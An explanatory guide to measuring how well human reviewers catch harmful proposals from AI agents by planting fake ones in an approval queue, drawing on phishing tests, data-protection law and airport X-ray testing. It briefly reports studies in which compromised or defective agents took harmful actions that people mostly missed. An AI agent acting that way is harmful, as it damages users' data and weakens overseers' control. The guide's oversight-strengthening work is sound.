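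It is unclear how often employers carry out such threats. Krebs on Security's *Should Failing Phish Tests Be a Fireable Offense?* (2019) describes a conference attendee whose employer had fired people for repeated failures, the first such case the writer had heard of. LaCour, a security executive, told Krebs on Security that policies this extreme were "pretty rare". Some of LaCour's clients instead required employees to take a class after the first failure, and after the second, their manager had to attend too.

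At San Diego, more than 1,900 people would have lost their jobs within eight months under a three-strikes rule, and many of them had probably just been unlucky.

### The case for keeping names

An organisation that stores only totals cannot offer extra help to the people who fail most often, but finding these people is easier than changing how they behave. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which employees who had failed at least five tests in two years had to take an intensive course. Over the next five tests, these employees still failed more often than other staff. They might have done even worse without the course, but the result gives little support for keeping names just to assign more training.

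A better use of names may be to limit the damage a mistake can do. Ambuj Kumar, who co-founded a security company, told Monsanto that employers could remove a vulnerable employee's administrator rights, so that a click on a real phishing email would cause less harm. This protects the organisation even if the employee never improves. The employee may still see it as a punishment, particularly if it makes their job harder, as losing external email would for many people.

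The other argument for individual records is accountability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Simulation Training Escalation* expresses doubt that employees will improve if they know that failing has no consequences. O'Reilly's book chapter *Miscellaneous Hints and Tricks* suggests that dismissing people for a first failure probably reduces failures, but acknowledges having no data.

Punishment probably reduces failures, at least for a while, as it did in experiments by Kim and colleagues and by CREST. But a brief training message also worked in CREST's experiment, so an employer who wants to punish people has to show that punishment adds enough to justify the harm.

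The accountability argument applies more strongly to reviewers than to email users, because checking proposals is a reviewer's job. A company that lets someone approve the deletion of customer records can reasonably expect that person to read the request. It doesn't follow that the company should enforce that expectation with covert tests.

### The case against using them for punishment

Almost every reviewer would eventually face discipline under a rule based on a fixed number of failures. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful proposals and gets ten planted ones a month. If each decision is independent, the chance of missing at least three in a year is 94%. Even a reviewer who catches 98% has a 43% chance of missing at least three. A minimum catch rate would avoid this problem, but an estimate of one reviewer's rate is very uncertain until the organisation has months of results.

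Punishment may also teach people to hide their mistakes. Crumbaugh expects frightened employees to report less, and Rohyt Belani, who heads a company that sells a phishing-reporting system, told Krebs on Security that staff begin to see the security team as "working for Human Resources". The prediction is plausible, but both have a commercial interest in gentler programmes and neither offers measurements.

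An employer's promise not to punish people who fail tests is also less reassuring if the employer punishes people who fall for real attacks. ITPro's *Four-in-ten employees sacked over email security breaches* describes a survey by the email security company Egress. According to Egress, just over half of the employees who fell for phishing attacks in the past year were disciplined, and four in ten lost their jobs. These figures seem too high to cover everyone who clicks on a phishing email, and may mainly reflect serious incidents. But an employee who reads the headline may well decide not to report falling for an attack.

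Staff seem to accept training much more readily than punishment. In the experiment by Schwab and colleagues, dismissal for clicking lowered a campaign's acceptability by 3.37 points on a ten-point scale, while training made no significant difference. Even an "employee interview" lowered it by 1.64 points, which is a concern for programmes like Oregon's, where a conversation with the manager is meant to help. Participants may have imagined a disciplinary interview, so a manager who wants to offer support should make that clear or have someone else hold the conversation.

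### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers test results that an organisation can trace to a person, even if a code replaces the name, as long as someone holds the key. Under Article 5, the organisation must collect the data for a specific purpose, keep no more than that purpose requires, and delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. Articles 15 and 16 give people the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected.

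An organisation therefore can't simply collect catch rates to improve its approval queue and later use them as grounds for dismissal. An automatic three-strikes rule could also conflict with Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person.

Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm (2020) reach a stricter conclusion for Germany in *Phishing-Kampagnen zur Mitarbeiter-Awareness*. They argue that employers must not penalise people for bad test results or have access to individual results. Ideally, the data should not identify teams either, because a bad team result also reflects on the members who did well. However, fully anonymous data cannot show whether the same people keep failing. Coded identities would solve this, but the employer would need a good reason to use them and a way to ensure that nobody could link the codes to names.

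Volkamer and colleagues also warn that a test should not reveal employees' private concerns. A click on a fake email about debt advice, for example, might suggest that the employee has money problems. Planted proposals rarely carry this risk, because they concern the agent's work.

Consent is a poor legal basis for such tests, partly because employees can withdraw it at any time. Volkamer and colleagues suggest a written agreement with the works council that lists the data, the purpose of collecting them and the criteria for judging results. After the campaign, the employer also has to tell the tested employees what it collected and why, who processed the data, and what rights they have.

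This analysis predates a March 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (case C-34/21), which held that special national rules on employee data must include specific measures to protect people's dignity, interests and fundamental rights. In its teaching slides, the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026), a German labour law institute, describes the ruling as very important. An employer should therefore check that an older agreement includes such measures.

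Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act also gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation board. German courts apply this to systems that are merely capable of such monitoring, so an approval log with reviewers' names would normally be covered even before anyone plants a test.

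American employers have much more freedom. California's standard requires state bodies to involve their legal and personnel departments, and it prohibits tests that violate labour law or union agreements. But it also requires them to retrain people who fall below the minimum, which is impossible without individual results. Colorado College's ladder would be very hard to defend under Volkamer and colleagues' reading of German law, so a company with staff in the United States and Germany may need separate rules.

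### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act neither requires nor forbids planted proposals. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so they don't cover every agent that deletes files. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

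A test could help an organisation show that its reviewers are competent, but the Act does not prescribe a method, and an announced exercise could serve the same purpose. The organisation should also be careful about using AI to score its reviewers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed high-risk uses, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on either date.

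### Why reviewers are more exposed than email users

An employee who ignores a phishing test leaves little trace, but the log already records every decision a reviewer makes, often with a reason and a time. Planted proposals have known correct answers, so a manager could grade the reviewer's decisions on them. The manager could also check how quickly the reviewer approved planted proposals they should have rejected, then search for the same pattern in thousands of their real decisions.

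Reviewers also often work in small teams, which makes it difficult to hide anyone's identity. Replacing names with codes offers little protection if the log shows a decision at three in the morning and only one person works nights. Team totals can also reveal individuals. If a team's catch rate rises sharply while one reviewer is on leave, the manager may blame that person, although the change could easily be due to chance.

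The pressure to look at individual results will be greatest after a real accident. Suppose a reviewer approves a deletion that destroys customer records, and the organisation still has a file showing that the reviewer failed to catch four deletions planted as tests. Managers will want to see that file, and a court may order the organisation to hand it over. Erasing individual results on a fixed schedule therefore protects reviewers better than a promise never to use them.

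### A rule for each purpose

An organisation can use an open examination to set a minimum standard for reviewers. Everyone would know the date and pass mark, and would judge the same cases with the same information. Someone who failed could practise and try again before approving high-stakes actions. The organisation can still use planted proposals to check attention in routine work, but it should keep individual results away from managers.

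The periods in this table are suggestions, and local law may require different ones.

| Purpose | What to keep | How long | Who sees it | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the queue | Team totals and common reasons for misses, without names | Two years | Everyone in the team | Anyone can challenge a test as unfair |
| Helping a reviewer | That person's decisions, reasons and times on planted proposals | Six months | The reviewer and two named organisers | A colleague outside the programme reviews the test |
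| Qualifying people for high-stakes reviews | Answers and result from the open examination | Until the next examination, at most a year | The reviewer and their manager | A second examiner marks it, and the reviewer can retake it |
| Investigating a real accident | The ordinary log of real decisions, without test results | As long as legal and security duties require | The investigators and the reviewer concerned | The reviewer adds their own account and corrects errors |

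Six months of results should give a rough idea of whether a reviewer needs help. If so, the organisers can offer a smaller workload or practice with a particular kind of script. They should not give the reviewer's name to a manager, even with good intentions, unless the reviewer agrees.

Reviewers can contest a result only if they can see it, so each needs access to their own tests, including the original prompt and the explanation of the harm. If the colleague who handles a complaint decides the test was unfair, the organisers should remove it from everyone's results.

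## Running planted proposals in a live approval queue

In experiments published in 2026, people caught from 9% to 76% of the harmful actions that AI agents took or proposed. The conditions varied widely, and none of the experiments reproduced a live queue in which harm is rare, so an organisation that wants to know its own catch rate has to measure it. The best model for doing this safely is airport security, which has shown fake weapons to X-ray screeners for more than two decades.

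### How often people catch an agent's harmful actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an approval queue, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The plainest gave a short description of the action, and the fullest also restated what the user had forbidden and explained what the action would do when combined with earlier steps.

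Other experiments hid the harm in ordinary work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday tasks, such as choosing between job candidates, and an agent they had secretly compromised. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people write six small programs with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal.

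*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, has by far the largest sample, with about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or block an agent's commands under time pressure.

| Study | How common harm was | Did people know to look for it? | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An attack in every scenario | No | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | No | 13.6% |
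| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | Partly | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest display | Half of requests | Yes | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Half of requests | Yes | 76% |
| scalex.dev | About a third of commands | Yes | About 66% |

The two lowest rates come from people who did not know the researchers were interested in harmful actions. (The 8.6% is the share who noticed an attack at all. Li and colleagues also report that 2.7% correctly identified it.) The highest rates come from people whose whole task was to spot harm and who saw it constantly. Reviewers with general notice of tests are somewhere in between, since they know harm is possible but rarely see any.

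The game's players chose to play, and many probably came from the programmers' forum where it drew attention, so they don't represent the average reviewer well. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking many safe commands too. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The fuller displays in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also had drawbacks. Volunteers with the fullest display took twice as long over each decision as those with the plainest (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer harmless requests (86% instead of 92%). Still, the 31-point gain in the catch rate is far larger than the gain from any lesson in the phishing trials. An organisation with poor prompts should probably fix them before it tests anybody.

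Asking reviewers how careful they are would be easier than testing them, but their answers would be unreliable. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People who review code carefully also don't necessarily review actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

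Approval records are also hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while writing fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, the reviewers were right to approve more.

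No organisation appears to have published an account of planting harmful proposals in a live approval queue. Peters (2026), a managing director at the consultancy RGP, recommends "injected failures" for people who review agents' work, and compares them to simulated phishing, but gives no example of anyone using them. Anthropic ran its study in a test environment. Some companies may plant proposals without publicising the practice, but a new organiser can't learn from their experience.

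### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners, like reviewers, look at a stream of items that are nearly always harmless and have to stop the rare dangerous one. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to test screeners on the job with a system called Threat Image Projection.

The system holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. It adds a randomly chosen image to the X-rays of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the fake. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't press the button in time when there is a fake gets a message about the miss.

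The best evidence on whether the scores reflect screeners' ability to find real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

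The fakes were easier to spot than the real items, though, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Anyone who plants proposals should expect the same bias, and use the catch rate more to compare months or kinds of harm than to predict what share of real harmful proposals reviewers will catch.

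It also took about 100 fakes per screener to get even a rough ranking, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 80% and ideally more than 90%. Reaching 90% would have taken 357 to 728 fakes in half a year. The number grew as the average score approached 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

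Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had already encountered this problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Their cabin-baggage screeners found nearly all the fakes, and even after seven months, individual screeners' scores on odd and even days had a correlation of only 0.33. For checked baggage, with harder images, the correlation reached 0.94 after 16 months. The cabin screeners also flagged between 0% and 19% of bags without a fake, depending on the screener. A few of those alarms may have been correct, but the range suggests that some screeners scored high by flagging bags too readily.

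These studies are about measurement. The average score at the European airport rose over the four years, but there was no comparison group of screeners who saw no fakes. The airport may have hired better people, or screeners may have learned to recognize the images.

### Why rare harm is easy to miss

Airports also hope the fakes will counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

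People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less willing to call something suspicious. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they answer "nothing there" faster and more readily, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects before they answer.

Planted proposals make a catch rate harder to interpret because they change how often a reviewer sees harmful ones. Suppose one real proposal in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and a reviewer handles 200 a day. The reviewer would meet a harmful one about every ten weeks. If the organiser plants one fake for every 200 real proposals, the reviewer meets a harmful one every day. For every 10,000 real proposals, the reviewer now sees 51 harmful ones, of which 50 are fake. The organiser therefore learns how often a reviewer catches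 harmful proposals after coming to expect one every day.

A calculation with d′, which measures how well someone separates harmful from harmless items, shows roughly how much that could matter. Under the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 who wrongly rejects 0.5% of harmless proposals catches 66% of harmful ones. If daily tests make the reviewer more willing to reject, so that false rejections rise to 2%, the catch rate rises to 83%. The reviewer is no better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and at 1,000 proposals a week now wrongly rejects 20 instead of five. If the tests stop, the catch rate may drift back towards 66%.

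Planting fake proposals less often disturbs reviewers less but produces results more slowly. If one proposal in 10,000 is fake, the organiser would wait more than two years for 12 results from one reviewer. A rate between one in 200 and one in 10,000 is a sensible compromise, and any report of the results should state the rate used.

The laboratory evidence on fixing the prevalence effect is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. For the few kinds of action that could do the worst damage, adding a second reviewer may therefore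 be more worthwhile than planting test proposals.

Any alertness that follows a mistake may also be brief. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be wrong. The result is still a reason not to plant two proposals close together, because the second would get unusual attention.

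### Preparing a run

Before drafting any planted proposals, the organiser should write down what the organisation will do differently depending on the result. For example, it could commit to requiring a second approval for deletions if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted ones. Without such a commitment, the programme easily turns into a check on individuals, and the usual sign of this is a manager asking which reviewers missed which proposals.

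The planted proposals should be copies of real ones with as few changes as possible, so that their length, wording and layout match. They also have to pass the tests for acceptable content. If the fakes have a recognisable style, reviewers will catch them for the wrong reason. To check for this in advance, the organiser can mix ten real, harmless requests with ten invented ones, also harmless and written in the same way as the fakes, and ask a colleague who knows the queue to pick out the invented ten. Someone who is guessing will get about five right and has only about a 1% chance of getting eight or more, so that score means the style is recognisable. During the run, signs that reviewers are recognising the fakes by their style include unusually fast rejections and reasons such as "looks like one of the tests".

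Approving a planted proposal must have no effect. The simplest way to ensure this is to show the reviewer the usual text and buttons with no command attached. Anthropic's study was similar in that only the text of the prompt changed. As a second safeguard, the software that carries out approved actions should refuse any proposal on the list of tests. As a third, the proposal should target a decoy, such as a folder of invented customer records. Any change to the decoy would then mean that a planted action had run.

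The less obvious buttons are the most likely to cause an accident. In LangChain's software, a planted proposal that the reviewer edits could go out as a new, real command. In the Strands toolkit, a reviewer who answers "trust" to a planted request would let later real requests from the same tool run without review. The organiser should first try every button on every planted proposal in a copy of the system.

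The organiser also needs a register of the planted proposals, listing each one's number, exact text, the reason it is harmful, the reviewer and the planned time. Only the organiser and the person on call should be able to read it, and nobody should be able to change it unnoticed. The organiser can compute a digital fingerprint of the finished file and leave it with an auditor, since any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. This stops anyone from dropping an embarrassing result or claiming after a real accident that it was only a test. If the catch rate suddenly jumps to nearly 100%, reviewers may have seen the register.

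Incident responders need to be able to enter a proposal's number at any hour and learn whether it is a test. Otherwise they may dismiss a real attack as a test, which is the worst thing the programme could cause. An early sign of this problem is a real harmful proposal that a reviewer rejected but nobody investigated, so the organiser should check for these weekly.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. If a reviewer rejects an agent's proposal as harmful and no test message appears, the proposal was real, and someone has to find out what the agent was doing.

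Finally, someone other than the organiser must be able to stop the run without asking permission, because the organiser will want to finish it. The organisation should agree the grounds for stopping in advance:

- a planted action has an effect outside the queue
- a test message fails to appear within a minute of the decision
- a customer, a bank or the police hear about a fake threat
- a real incident begins
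- a reviewer is seriously distressed

To stop the run, the person on call withdraws every planted proposal still awaiting a decision and tells anyone who has raised the alarm about one that it was a test. The organiser should rehearse this with an unannounced call. If nobody answers within half an hour, the organisation isn't ready to start.

### Inserting, revealing and cleaning up

Software should insert each planted proposal at a random moment in the reviewer's shift and record how many proposals the reviewer has already handled. Reviewers' attention fades as they work. Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session, and CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes airport data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes of heavy work. If most of January's planted proposals arrive early in a shift and most of February's arrive late, the team will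 seem to have got worse.

A planted proposal can also arrive at an implausible time, such as an hour after the agent that supposedly sent it finished its job. Reviewers who ask why that agent is still running have noticed a flaw in the test, so the organiser should exclude the result.

Airport supervisors can adjust tests of X-ray screeners while the tests are running. *Threat image projection*, a page by the scanner maker Rapiscan, lists settings for how often fake threats appear, how long screeners have to decide and which images the system uses. An organiser who changes a similar setting for planted proposals should note the date, because catch rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

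Reviewers should be told that a proposal was planted as soon as they decide on it. In April 2006, a failure to identify a test closed the security checkpoints at Atlanta's airport. A screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, according to AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown*. Nothing happened, so she told her supervisor. The software normally flashes "This is a test" after a brief delay, according to Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Staff searched the bags by hand and found no bomb, but they couldn't treat that as an all-clear because they didn't know the image was a test. The checkpoints stayed closed for about two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A 'Suspicious Image' Disrupts Atlanta Airport*.

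The screener acted correctly. The airport needed a second way to discover that the image was fake, and an approval queue needs one too. The software should alert the organiser whenever a reviewer decides on a fake proposal and no message follows to reveal the test. The incident report form should automatically check the proposal's number against the register, so that a false alarm ends before anyone calls out an incident team. A report that contains a planted number means that the reveal failed or came too late.

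After the reveal, the organiser should mark each planted proposal as a test in the approval log. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity, as an auditable record of human oversight. Without the test label, a reviewer who approved a fake proposal to delete customer data would be on record as having authorised a real deletion. The organiser should not delete the entry, because gaps in an audit record look like tampering, but can remove the reviewer's name when the individual results expire.

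Copies may survive elsewhere, such as in dashboards or in the agent's memory. They do the most harm in the training data of an automated check that learns from reviewers' decisions, because each fake that a reviewer wrongly approved would train the check to approve similar deletions. The organiser should search each system for the planted numbers and check that the number of marked entries matches the register. If an auditor later asks about a deletion that nobody can trace, the cleaning was incomplete.

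The report should account for every proposal in the register, including those the organiser withdrew. If its total doesn't match the register's, someone may have left out awkward results.

### A twelve-week plan for ten reviewers

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 200 proposals a day, or 10,000 a week as a team. The organiser plants one proposal per reviewer per week, which is one in 1,000, or 120 over the 12-week run. If one real proposal in 10,000 is seriously harmful, about 12 harmful proposals will arrive in the same period.

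The organiser writes 12 kinds of harmful proposal, three of which are deletions, and ten versions of each. Each of the ten reviewers gets every kind once, in a different order, so they all face tests of similar difficulty and no week is much harder than another. At 15 minutes each, the 120 versions take 30 hours to write.

| Weeks | What happens | What the organiser checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Reviewers get general notice. The organiser tries every button in a copy of the system and rehearses a stop. | How long ordinary decisions take, and how many false rejections there are |
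| 1 | The organiser plants ten proposals and watches each one live. | Nothing happens outside the queue, and every test message appears |
| 2 to 4 | Software plants 30 more at random times. | Whether reviewers recognise fakes by their style |
| End of 4 | The person on call decides whether the run continues. | Safety problems and false rejections, but not the catch rate |
| 5 to 12 | Software plants the remaining 80. | Whether reviewers who meet a kind late catch it more often than those who met it early |
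| After 12 | The organiser finishes cleaning the logs and writes the report. | The register and the logs agree |

The review after week four excludes the catch rate because a low figure may tempt the organiser to make the remaining tests easier. The organiser does need to check false rejections by then. If the team normally makes 100 false rejections a week and makes more than 150 for two weeks in a row, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the organiser should pause the run and talk to the reviewers.

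Suppose the organiser withdrew six of the 120 proposals, four because a reviewer was on leave and two because of a real outage (all figures here are invented). Reviewers caught 88 of the other 114, or 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 84%. The reviewer's reason identified the harm in 70 of the 88 catches, so the team understood only 61% of the 114 proposals.

The team also stopped nine real harmful proposals during the run. If reviewers catch real ones at the same 77% rate as planted ones, about 12 arrived and three got through. The number missed could well be higher, because planted proposals may be easier to catch than real ones, as the airport's fake weapons were. This estimate may be the most valuable result of the run, because the organisation can now search its approved actions for the harmful ones that reviewers missed.

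The organisation should begin with deletions, because reviewers caught only 12 of the 30 planted deletions (40%), compared with 76 of the 84 other planted proposals (90%). The rate for deletions is below the 50% minimum the organisation had set, so it introduces a second approval for them. With only 30 tests, the true rate could be from about 25% to 58%, so the reviewers may be just above the minimum. But a second approval adds little work if deletions are a small part of the queue, and the organisation can drop it if a later run goes better.

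The plan is far too small to judge individuals. At one result a week, it would take nearly two years to collect the 100 or so that the airport needed for even a rough ranking. The plan also can't show much about improvement, because with 57 results in each half of the run, the catch rate would have to change by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.
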